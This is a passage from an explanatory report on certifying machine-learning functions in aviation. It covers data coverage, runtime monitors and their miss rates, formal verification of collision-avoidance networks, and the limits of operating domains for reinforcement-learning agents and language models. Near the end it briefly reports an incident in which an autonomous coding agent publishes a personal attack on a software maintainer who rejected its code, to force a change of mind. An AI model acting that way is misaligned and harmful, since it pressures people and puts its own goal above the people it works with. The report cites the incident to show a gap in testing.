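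One of those detectors scored 59.0 on real daytime images, slightly more than the detector trained on real images. In *LARD 2.0*, X-Plane transferred worst to other renderers. The two experiments used different detectors and images, but they suggest that transfer between renderers poorly predicts transfer from a renderer to the real world.

EASA prefers real data in the test set, so an applicant who relies on rendered images should expect to justify them. The most direct evidence would come from recreating real photographs at the same position, time and weather, and comparing the network's errors on each pair. Matching failure rates would not be enough, because the network could be failing on different images. Suppose it misses 20 runways in 1,000 photographs and 20 in their replicas, but only two of these are the same runways. The rendered images would then give the right failure rate, but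 a developer could not use them to find out which landings are difficult.

The comparison has to be made separately for each condition, because a good match in sunshine is not evidence of a good match in fog. Some conditions are too rare or dangerous to photograph, so the developer has to argue from milder cases, for example by showing that the match holds as fog thickens. An assessor may reasonably limit how far that argument extends. Even if the rendering is perfectly faithful, it can only cover missing cases that someone has described.

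### How monitors work

In service, a monitor can reject an input before the system acts on the model's output. An *ODD monitor* compares listed parameters with their limits. For a landing system, it could take the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and its attitude from inertial sensors, and reject the image if roll exceeds 10 degrees. Engineers can verify these rules like other software, but the monitor cannot detect anything missing from the list.

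An *out-of-distribution monitor* estimates whether an input looks unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues built a simple one:

1. Measure the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in every training image.
2. Fit a statistical distribution to each of these properties.
3. Set limits that cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%.
4. In service, reject any image that falls outside the limits on any property.

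This monitor can catch haze or a dirty lens without anyone listing them in advance, as long as they change one of the four properties enough. A truck parked on the runway would probably change none of them. The engineers still chose the parameters, but these describe the image rather than the world.

Dario and colleagues also tested a monitor of the network itself. It collects values from the network's last layer during correct detections and draws boxes around groups of them. It rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a related method, checking whether the network's internal representation contains the features that its estimate has been shown to rely on. An image can look normal and produce a confident estimate even when those features are absent.

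### How many errors they catch

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 rendered LARD images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The runway detector made an error on 20.2% of the images. They report every outcome as a share of all images, and the table converts these shares into rates.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
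|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network's last layer | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together catch about half of the errors, and that their separate gains nearly add up. These results look much less impressive after the conversion, because a monitor that rejected images at random would reject the same share of errors as of correct results, and the first two monitors barely do better than that. Their gains would nearly add up even if both rejected images at random. With all three in place, the detector is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accept.

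Judging an ODD monitor this way is not entirely fair, because its purpose is to enforce the limits whether or not the network makes a mistake. But the result does show that the detector's performance does not start to collapse at the edge of the approach cone, since it was wrong on 22% of images outside the cone and 20% of those inside.

The out-of-distribution monitor rejected 19% of all images. If its limits cut off the lowest and highest 1% of values for each of four properties, it should reject at most about 8% of images that resemble the training data. The new runways therefore probably look different from the 22 in the training set, which is evidence that the training set was too narrow.

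Results on deliberately degraded images varied even more. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image with strong defocus blur, which is acceptable if something else can take over. With medium frosted blur, the detector's error rate rose to 39%, but the monitor caught only 16% of the errors and rejected 22% of the correct results. Under the heaviest noise, the last-layer monitor caught 6% of errors and rejected 46% of correct results.

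These three monitors are deliberately simple, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the systems would not be available often enough for safety-critical use. But together the monitors miss more than half of network failures, far more than the one in 1,000 allowed in the earlier landing example.

### Why no monitor can learn to recognise everything new

Better monitors will improve on these figures, but what any monitor can learn from ordinary data is limited. Fang (2024) proves several impossibility theorems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In the usual formal setting, a monitor learns from samples of one distribution, the ordinary inputs, and must then separate new ordinary inputs from those of a second distribution it has never seen.

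If the same input can come from either the training distribution or another one, no monitor can always tell which it came from. An aged LED may give the same electrical response as a new LED of another colour, and a monitor that receives only that response can't tell them apart. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection may be impossible to learn even when the two distributions don't overlap. Some, but not all, of the unlearnable cases become learnable if the amount of training data needed is allowed to depend on the distributions.

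For example, suppose a monitor learns from 1,000 independent images, none of which shows haze. Haze may be an ordinary condition that occurs in one image in 1,000, in which case there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none. Or it may be a new condition in which the network fails. The monitor has the same 1,000 images in both cases, so it must treat haze the same way. If it accepts haze, it misses the new condition, and if it rejects haze, it raises false alarms in an ordinary one. More data would settle the question for haze, but the same argument would always apply to some rarer condition.

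Detection can become learnable if the kinds of input that may appear are restricted, and Fang gives conditions under which it does. One simple restriction is to assume that every new kind of input differs from all ordinary inputs by at least some fixed distance. A monitor can then reject anything at least that far from its nearest training example, provided every ordinary input has a training example closer than that. With many parameters, this could take as many examples as filling every bin of the full grid. The assumption also has to come from knowledge of the world, because data on ordinary inputs can't confirm it.

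A developer can reasonably claim that a monitor detects a stated list of changes at stated severities, such as fog of a given density or a given loss of focus, with measured rates of missed errors and false alarms. Tests on known examples cannot support a claim that the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs in general.

### The fallback behind the monitor

A monitor makes a system safer only if something else can do the job when the monitor rejects an input. VerticalCAS could fall back on the original table of scores, although the networks are meant to save the memory that table takes up. A landing system could switch to another navigation source, hand control to the pilot, or abandon the approach and go around.

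The fallback has to work in the conditions that triggered the monitor. If fog causes the rejection, a second camera will probably fail too, and so may a pilot who has to see the runway. The fallback also needs enough time. The approach segment in *LARD 2.0* ends 280 metres before the runway threshold, and an airliner flying at 70 metres per second covers that distance in four seconds. A developer may therefore need stricter limits early in the approach, when a change of plan is still easy.

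False alarms affect safety as well as convenience, because each one puts the aircraft into a less common procedure. If a monitor caused one unnecessary go-around in every 100 approaches, the cargo airline with 400 flights a week would make four unnecessary go-arounds a week. Waiting for several rejected frames in a row before raising an alarm would help with brief disturbances, but not with low sun, which can affect every frame until landing.

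A second source of position can serve as a check as well as a backup. When the system compares it with the network's estimate, as in the landing example earlier, a large disagreement reveals an error even if nobody listed its cause, such as shadows or haze, beforehand. The comparison fails when both sources are wrong in the same way, or when the error is too small to distinguish from their normal differences.

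### Turning service records into data requirements

EASA's continuous safety assessment requires the applicant to collect operational data and use them to check that design assumptions still hold. The deployment stage of AMLAS likewise calls for developers to monitor their assumptions and log erroneous behaviour. Both can help developers find conditions missing from the original data, but only if the system records the information needed to identify them.

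It is a mistake to record only the inputs that a monitor rejects, because this loses every error that the monitor misses. In the tests by Dario and colleagues, the detector was wrong on 24% of the images that the three monitors rejected and on 18% of those they accepted. An engineer who reviewed a random sample of accepted images would find errors almost as often as in the rejected ones, and these would be errors that the monitors had missed. Records also contain little data about conditions outside the ODD if the system switches the function off there.

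A developer needs to know the right answer to recognise an error. For landings, the developer can calculate where the runway should appear in each image from the aircraft's recorded position. Chigot and colleagues labelled their real images this way, using GPS positions, but warn that miscalibration and cloud can produce wrong labels. A developer could then examine every landing where the detector's output differs from the label. Like the comparison with a second source, this can expose causes that nobody had parameterised, but only after they occur. By the rule of three, the cargo airline would need about a year and a half to be reasonably sure of recording a condition that arises once in 10,000 flights.

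Suppose the developer had found TaxiNet's shadow fault in recorded taxi runs instead of a simulator. After noticing that the failures cluster on clear afternoons, the developer should confirm the cause with a controlled test. The position of the shadow should then become an ODD parameter with its own data requirement, as with the rivets in the damage photographs.

After collecting the images and retraining the network, the developer needs a fresh test set and new monitor settings. The limits of the out-of-distribution monitor come from the old training images, and the boxes around the last layer come from the old network, so the developer has to set and test both again before the new version flies.

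## When the data are complete and behaviour is still unsafe

Suppose every bin in the ODD holds enough samples. Stefani and colleagues, who counted the VerticalCAS combinations, call this kind of coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety". They compare it with a model from software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the run corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Having a sample in a bin guarantees only the first of these three conditions, that the faulty code runs.

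A function learned from complete data can still be unsafe for at least four reasons. It may be wrong for inputs that lie between the samples. Another training run on the same data may produce a different function with the same test score. Whether the output is safe may depend on a variable that nobody listed. Finally, the system's own actions may lead to situations that the data don't contain.

### Wrong advice between the covered points

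The best-studied example is a set of 45 neural networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes from an early version of the system. Each network covers one combination of previous advisory and time until vertical separation is lost. It takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The table spans the whole range of inputs, so training data taken from it are about as complete as they can be.

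*Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver of the same name that looks for errors without sampling. Each network has 300 units, and each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. If an engineer fixes which units are on, the rest of the problem is linear and easy to solve, but there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) ways to fix them. The solver lets units break their rule temporarily, then repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, unit on and unit off, only when repeated repairs of the same unit fail. The engineer specifies a region of inputs and a forbidden output. If the solver finds an input in the region that produces that output, it is a counterexample. If the solver rules out every case, no input in the region produces the forbidden output, including inputs that lie between the samples.

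| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, violated on 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Held |
| Consistent advice in a particular region (four properties) | 1 each | Held |
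| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The violation in the last row was a real error, because the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable because the property was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

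Even the description of a property can be wrong. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes the second-row property as forbidding "clear of conflict" as the *best* advisory, which is nearly the reverse of the actual property. An assessor should read the formula given to the solver as well as its description.

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) checked a larger version of the VerticalCAS networks for a property closer to safety. An advisory is "safeable" if, after the pilot has followed it for one second, strengthening or reversing it can still prevent a near collision. If the system always gives a safeable advisory when one exists, an intruder that starts in a safeable position can never come too close. Reluplex completed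 42,032 queries in 11 hours and found counterexamples for 3,957 of them (9.4%). In two-thirds of these, the network's advisory was "clear of conflict".

This doesn't mean the advice is unsafe in 9.4% of encounters, because each query covers a thin slice of the states where one advisory is unsafe and another would be safe, and a single counterexample doesn't show how large the faulty area is. Many counterexamples also lie on the boundary between "climb" and "descend". The unsafe regions for those two advisories meet at a point, and a network could pass only by switching at exactly that point. Julian and colleagues consider this too strict and propose checking only states where at least two advisories are safeable.

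Other counterexamples are harder to justify, such as the network advising "clear of conflict" shortly before a collision. Julian and colleagues suggest using these counterexamples to refine the policy as well as the network, so some of the bad advice may already be in the table. If so, a network that reproduced its complete training data perfectly would still be unsafe.

### Errors at the covered points themselves

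A network can also be wrong on the examples it learned from. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* trained new vertical and horizontal networks on every grid point and tested them on the same points. Even with the best of five training runs, the networks were right at only 97.77% of the vertical points and 99.65% of the horizontal ones. The nine vertical networks together have about 36.5 million grid points, which leaves roughly 800,000 known errors.

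A safety net is a lookup table that stores the correct advisory for each of these errors. The system checks the table first and uses the network only when it finds no entry. For the vertical function, the table takes up 99.4% of the memory used by the table and network together, although a more compact format would shrink it considerably. This repair depends on having a complete table of correct answers, and nothing comparable exists for a runway detector.

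The system rounds every input to the nearest grid point so that the check can be exhaustive. The paper describes the resulting generalisation gap as "identically zero by construction" and presents this as a way to meet EASA's objective LM-04. This is true on the grid, but the vertical grid has only 65 altitudes across 16,000 feet, an average step of 250 feet, and the right advisory for the rounded altitude may be wrong for the real one. An earlier safety net for the horizontal function covered the space between points by checking whole boxes of inputs. It used 304,000 boxes and covered only fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of time.

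### What formal proofs can and can't close

Wrong advice doesn't always lead to a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that their VerticalCAS networks, which disagree with the table about one time in twenty, never allow a near collision under stated assumptions. They divided the inputs into 653,600 cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory that could occur anywhere in each cell. They then calculated, second by second, which cells an encounter could reach. No reachable cell contained a near collision. This remained true when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but the proof failed at 6.

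Verification took only five and a half hours of processor time, which makes this approach attractive for small functions. But the proof assumes that the intruder is in level flight and covers vertical rates only up to 2,500 feet per minute, while the table goes up to 6,000. Teuber and colleagues use a different method for their unlimited-time proofs. They start with a set of control actions already proved safe, derive a specification for the network from it, and prove that the network meets that specification. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) builds the safeable property into the network's structure, which removes the need to check it afterwards, with no reported loss of accuracy.

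Solvers have also become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that includes 186 checks of the ACAS Xu networks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each check.

Image classifiers remain much harder to verify. In one of the competition's other benchmarks, each check tests whether a classifier gives the same answer when every pixel of one small photograph changes by a tiny amount. A leading verifier ran 60,000 such checks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and reached no answer on 2,994. One of these classifiers was right on 83.5% of photographs but both right and provably stable on only 66%. Even a successful check covers only tiny changes to a photograph the developer already has, so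 it can't show what happens between one runway image and the next.

A proof can also fail because of rounding. Many solvers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the network runs with rounded numbers, so an input very close to a boundary can be safe in the proof and unsafe on the computer. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules this year because two contradictory answers could both count as correct under the earlier tolerance. An applicant who relies on a proof should check that it holds for the software and hardware that will be used in flight.

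If a property fails for some inputs, the applicant also needs to know how often it fails. The 2026 work on probabilistic verification calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation, and on the ACAS Xu networks its bounds were mostly tighter than those of an earlier method. The calculation needs a distribution of inputs, so the applicant again has to defend the claim that this distribution is representative.

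Besides data coverage, EASA asks applicants to verify both the trained model (LM-10) and the implemented model (IMP-11) against their requirements, and to show that behaviour is stable and robust across the ODD, including edge and corner cases. Proposed Issue 03 renumbers these objectives and splits LM-04 into a bound estimated beforehand and one verified on the trained model. Formal proof can provide much of the evidence EASA asks for when a function has only a few inputs, but most of the evidence for a camera function still has to come from testing.

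### Same data, different functions

Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary test images, but more than two points on pixelated versions. Models that detect diabetic eye disease also had similar results on the camera types in the training data, but their results varied more on a type the data lacked.

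They call the problem underspecification because the data and the test score don't determine which of many functions training will produce. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen report a more extreme case. They trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first and so doesn't follow from it, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

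A fair objection is that these stress tests use inputs the training data didn't cover. If the ODD had listed pixelation, the developer would have had to collect pixelated images, and the copies would probably have agreed more closely. But this defence of completeness depends on the ODD listing every condition that matters.

Later work also suggests that the problem is smaller within the covered conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that for many data sets, with some exceptions, a model's ordinary test accuracy closely predicts its accuracy under changed conditions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2024) found that repeated training runs of standard image classifiers hardly differ in their true average accuracy, even when their scores on a particular test set differ.

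Two sets of networks can have the same average accuracy but make their errors at different points. Suppose a developer trains two complete sets of nine vertical networks, and each set is right at 97.77% of the 36.5 million grid points. The two sets could disagree at anywhere from none of the points to 4.5% of them, or 1.6 million. One set might make its errors when the aircraft are far apart and the other just before a collision. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* also reports that, even with complete data, adding units beyond 50 to 100 per layer barely changed the median result but made repeated runs differ much more.

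For this reason, evidence about behaviour applies to one trained network, not to the data set or training method. If the developer retrains, even on identical data, the old counterexamples and proofs no longer apply. EASA partly addresses this by asking for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability. A developer can go further by training ten networks, comparing their advice across the ODD, and examining the bins where they disagree. Disagreement shows that the data don't determine the answer there, but agreement is weaker evidence because all ten may have learned the same mistake.

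### Variables nobody listed

Chest X-rays provide an example of a hidden subgroup. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines a model that detects a collapsed lung. The model's score is how often it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, and 0.77 on those who didn't. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the model did worse on the untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis.

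The model had probably learned to recognise the drain, a shortcut that works on most positive images. A count of images by diagnosis, age and sex could have shown complete coverage without revealing this, because the labels didn't include drains. After a radiologist labelled the drains, two ordinary test scores were enough to expose the problem.

Luettig and colleagues describe the Overarching Properties, which address such behaviour more directly and which the FAA supports as an alternative route to approval. One of them, innocuity, requires that any part of the implementation not needed for the intended behaviour have no unacceptable impact. Recognising drains would fall under this property. A coverage figure provides no evidence of innocuity, because it counts inputs and doesn't identify which of their features the model uses.

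The aviation equivalent in VerticalCAS is the pilot's reaction time, which isn't an input to the networks and which the PYCASX team set to zero. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed a delay of three seconds, many near collisions became reachable. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the system advises a descent. The pilot is still following an older advisory to climb, so the ownship rises past the intruder, and the system now reverses its advice. This can happen again and again. Holding the advisory after the first reversal removed the near collisions, so the remedy was a change to the logic and not more data. With sensor errors of up to 5% in position, they couldn't prove the horizontal function safe either, for a similar reason. (A failed proof doesn't establish that a collision can happen, because the method allows for more movement than is physically possible.)

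Someone could have listed drains and reaction times as variables. Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that the main difficulty may be the number of rare surprises. Fixing each one as it appears works well if there are few kinds, but hardly helps if there are very many. The invented figures below show this effect for two functions that look equally safe at first.

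| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 10,000 flights | 1 in 100 million flights |
| Frequency of any surprise | 1 in 1,000 flights | 1 in 1,000 flights |
| Surprises in the first 100,000 flights | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds found and fixed | All 10, almost certainly | About 100 |
| Frequency of any surprise afterwards | Almost zero | 0.999 in 1,000 flights |

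In the right-hand column, a hundred successful fixes lower the risk by 0.1%. Halving the risk would take about 69 million flights. The cargo airline with 400 flights a week would need more than 3,300 years to fly that many, though a fleet a thousand times larger that shared its records could do so in a little over three years.

The conclusion depends on whether the tail is that heavy and the surprises are unrelated. A better camera might remove thousands of kinds of surprise at once, and a second source of position data could make many of the others harmless. The developer can check which column is closer to reality by looking at whether the surprises in the records repeat. If they do, fixes will help, but if almost every one is new, the Good-Turing estimate described earlier will stay close to 1 in 1,000 however many the developer fixes.

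### Situations the system creates

A function that controls an aircraft influences its own future inputs. This is a problem in imitation learning, where developers train the function on recordings of people. Suppose it learns from skilled pilots and makes an error with probability *ε* each second in situations that pilots get into. After an error, the aircraft may be in a situation that no pilot in the recordings faced, and the function may then be wrong for the rest of the encounter.

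Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out the consequences in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If the encounter lasts *T* seconds, an error in second *t* can spoil that second and all those after it, *T* − *t* + 1 in total. Adding these up gives an expected number of wrong seconds of up to:

*ε* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2

So the worst case grows with the square of *T*. With an error rate of 0.1% and an encounter of 40 seconds, the worst case is 0.82 wrong seconds per encounter, compared with 0.04 if each error affected only its own second. A test set taken from the pilots' recordings would still give an error rate of 0.1%. It represents how pilots fly, but it needs to represent the operation with the function in control.

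This is a worst case, and many systems recover from small errors by themselves. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) also proposed a remedy, DAgger. Developers let the function fly, ask an expert what the function should have done in each situation it reached, add these examples to the training data, and repeat. For an aircraft, they would have to do this flying in a simulator. With DAgger, the expected cost grows only in proportion to *T*, provided the expert can recover from the function's errors. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that learning from recordings alone can avoid the growth with *T* under certain conditions, including a limit on the total cost of an encounter.

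Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found sequences of advisories from the ACAS Xu networks that end in a near collision, even though the networks' table includes the states that follow bad advisories as well as good ones. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from every possible near collision, one second at a time, to see whether an ordinary encounter could lead to it. Their method rounds the inputs to make this feasible, so they replayed each result on the original networks to confirm it. They usually found the first cases in less than a minute.

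In one case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the ownship was too slow to escape. More training data within the same range would not have helped. In a third, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as an input angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and a bin count would also place them far apart.

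Ordinary simulation would have had trouble finding some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran repeated batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used to evaluate the original system. A batch contained an average of 17 near collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they started at different altitudes and the gap was closing. About 93% of batches of the second kind would therefore have contained none. Filling bins with starting positions can't reliably reveal this kind of fault, because the fault depends on a whole sequence of advisories.

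The same method can support a claim of safety within limits. For an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved the version with rounded inputs safe in about half an hour. At 964 feet per second, they found a near collision with the original networks. A developer could therefore restrict the ODD to the proven speed range and include the rounding step in the deployed system, so that the proof applies to that system. The function would then serve far fewer aircraft.

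### Coverage inside the network

Since covering the inputs doesn't ensure safe behaviour, a natural idea is to measure coverage inside the network. Stefani and colleagues note that full coverage of the ODD doesn't guarantee that the network's internal representation is covered evenly. The network may place inputs with different meanings close together and inputs that look alike far apart.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known measure, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore*. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one test switches on. A VerticalCAS network has 125 hidden units, and a few dozen varied encounters would probably switch on nearly all of those that can be switched on. But the network's advice depends on the pattern of units that are on and off, and there could be up to 2¹²⁵ patterns, or about 4 × 10³⁷.

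The evidence that neuron coverage predicts faults is poor. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated tests to raise neuron coverage. These tests found fewer defects, and their images looked less natural. This agrees with the doubts Luettig and colleagues reported and with MLEAP's results on aircraft damage.

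Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, measured the variety of a test set using features that a separate, already trained network extracted from each image. Test sets with more varied features tended to reveal more distinct faults, while the coverage measures they tried were a poor guide. A developer with a million unlabelled runway images could use such a score to decide which thousand to label first. However, the score has no natural maximum, so it can't show that testing is complete, and the separate network may not capture the image properties that the runway detector is sensitive to.

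## Systems that have no fixed data set or operating domain

The requirements discussed so far can be met only if someone can inspect the data set and compare it with an ODD. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no data set until it starts to act. A general-purpose language model is trained on an enormous data set, but the firm that builds on the model can't see it, and nobody can list the conditions in which people will use the model.

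### When the agent produces its own data

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many attempts, called episodes, it adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, to collect more reward. The developer chooses the environment and the reward, but the agent's actions determine which states it encounters.

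A coverage claim then has two parts. The first is that episodes start in environments covering all the required conditions, which a developer can count in bins as before. The second concerns the states the agent visits from those starts, and it is much harder to support. A collision-avoidance agent that learns early to climb will get little practice at descending. Some states also lie at the end of a long sequence of actions. An agent that picks at random among five advisories once a second has a one in 9.8 million chance of producing any particular ten-second sequence.

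Even if the agent visited a state, it may have done so only early in training, under a policy that has since changed. The developer therefore needs a log of the states the final policy visits, and tests that start from states it rarely reaches by itself.

Recorded operations are better evidence about the conditions a system starts in than about those its own actions create. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent trained in a simulation of the London Area Control Centre that draws on records of more than 20 million flights. Those records can show that the starting traffic is realistic. But if the agent gives instructions that human controllers wouldn't, the resulting traffic may not resemble anything in the records.

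### Restating the data requirements

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, made only a small change to the wording of its objectives for autonomous systems. The previous version referred to training, test and verification data, which implied supervised learning. The new version asks that "operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated" (SCSC, 2022). To check that a system meets this objective, a developer has to know what the training inputs were, but a simulator can produce millions of inputs that nobody saves.

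EASA's Issue 02 concentrates on supervised learning that ends before deployment. It acknowledges reinforcement learning but does not yet fully address it, as *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains. The draft Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, lists scenarios, along with training data and knowledge bases, as things that must be correct, complete and representative. This suggests that EASA wants applicants to show that their scenarios are complete even where there are no fixed samples to count. The wording is the essay's paraphrase, however, so an applicant should work from the objectives themselves.

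*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS in more detail. It applies AMLAS's four data properties to the simulator and the training process.

| Property | Meaning for a simulator-trained agent |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Simulated inputs resemble those that the deployed system will supply |
| Completeness | The simulator adequately covers the operating environment |
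| Accuracy | The simulator reproduces real-world dynamics |
| Balance | Training encourages exploration and returns to states where appropriate |

Three plans replace the three data sets. The training plan sets out the simulator, how episodes start and end, and what the team records. The developers use the internal test plan for their own evaluation. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see during development.

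The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests, 1,000 trials | Verification, 500 random trials | Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal before its energy runs out | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
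| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements from random starts but missed two of them from starts near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise revising the plans. Training placed every object at random, so if the arena were 4 metres square, only about five of the 500 planned training episodes would begin between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle, as the targeted tests did.

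The passes are also weaker evidence than they look. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error on 60.2% is about three percentage points, so the true success rate could easily be below 60%. Likewise, the true rate behind the 57.6% result could be 60% or higher. The 20-step limit applies to each mission, but the results are averages. If 70% of missions spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent 41, the average would be 15.8, but 30% of missions would break the limit.

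The reward function needs the same scrutiny as a data requirement, because it influences where the agent goes and so what data it produces. Imrie and colleagues define this function at the learning stage and leave its overlap with the data stage to future work. Their published formula subtracts a negative penalty, so a collision would add 10 to the reward and training would encourage the agent to hit the obstacle. Their formal properties also swap the codes for hitting the obstacle and reaching the goal. Both are presumably mistakes in the write-up, since the results suggest that the team ran a correct version, but an assessor should check the version they ran.

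All of this assumes that learning stops before release. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA distinguishes "learned" systems from "learning" ones and will focus its first approvals on models that stay fixed. If an agent kept learning in service, its coverage evidence would soon be out of date.

### Why nobody can list an ODD for open text

A developer could describe the prompts to a language model by language, length and topic, but these don't determine the right answer. "Descend to 3,000 feet" and "do not descend to 3,000 feet" have the same language and topic and nearly the same length, but opposite meanings. Treating each word as a parameter would produce too many combinations to cover, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words.

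Camera images raised a similar difficulty, but the task was fixed, so engineers could ask what makes a runway hard to see. The user of a general-purpose model sets the task in the prompt, so the developer would have to list the tasks and the conditions for each, and define a correct answer for every task.

Tools widen the domain further, because the model then receives whatever its actions bring back. Anthropic (2026) recounts an incident in which a maintainer of a software library rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a change of mind. People testing a coding agent would naturally vary the programming language, program size and kind of bug, but few would have thought to test how the agent responds to rejection.

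Benchmarks can sample only part of this space. *Pre-Flight* (2026) measures knowledge of aviation operations and finds that even the strongest models tested fall clearly short of operational reliability. The benchmark does not yet cover open-ended or tool-assisted tasks, so a better score would not show that a model was ready for them.

### Training data that only the provider can see

A firm that builds on another company's model cannot inspect, audit or reproduce the model's training data. Standard Intelligence concludes that the firm therefore cannot meet the data requirements of Article 10 of the AI Act for the model's original training.

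The same obstacle arises under EASA's Issue 02, because the applicant can't explain how the provider managed the data unless the provider discloses this. The applicant also can't easily show that its test questions were absent from the provider's data, so a good score may partly reflect memorized answers. The applicant can still document its own instructions, fine-tuning examples and test set. Evidence from those tests applies only to the version of the model tested, which the provider may replace.

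Aviation guidance on generative AI is at an early stage. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 brings large language models into scope and allows off-the-shelf models if their criticality is strictly limited and their performance is carefully evaluated. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the rules proposed in November 2025 cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow.

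In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still ties evidence to a "declared operational domain" and suggests asking applicants what the system should *not* be used for. It also says that a tool may not need qualification (formal approval of the tool itself) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that depends on such review. A language model proposes hazards, drawing on aviation incident reports, and an expert must accept each one before it enters any document used for certification. The expert can remove bad proposals, but a hazard the model never proposed will stay missing unless the expert thinks of it.

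### Restricting the task until a domain can be written down

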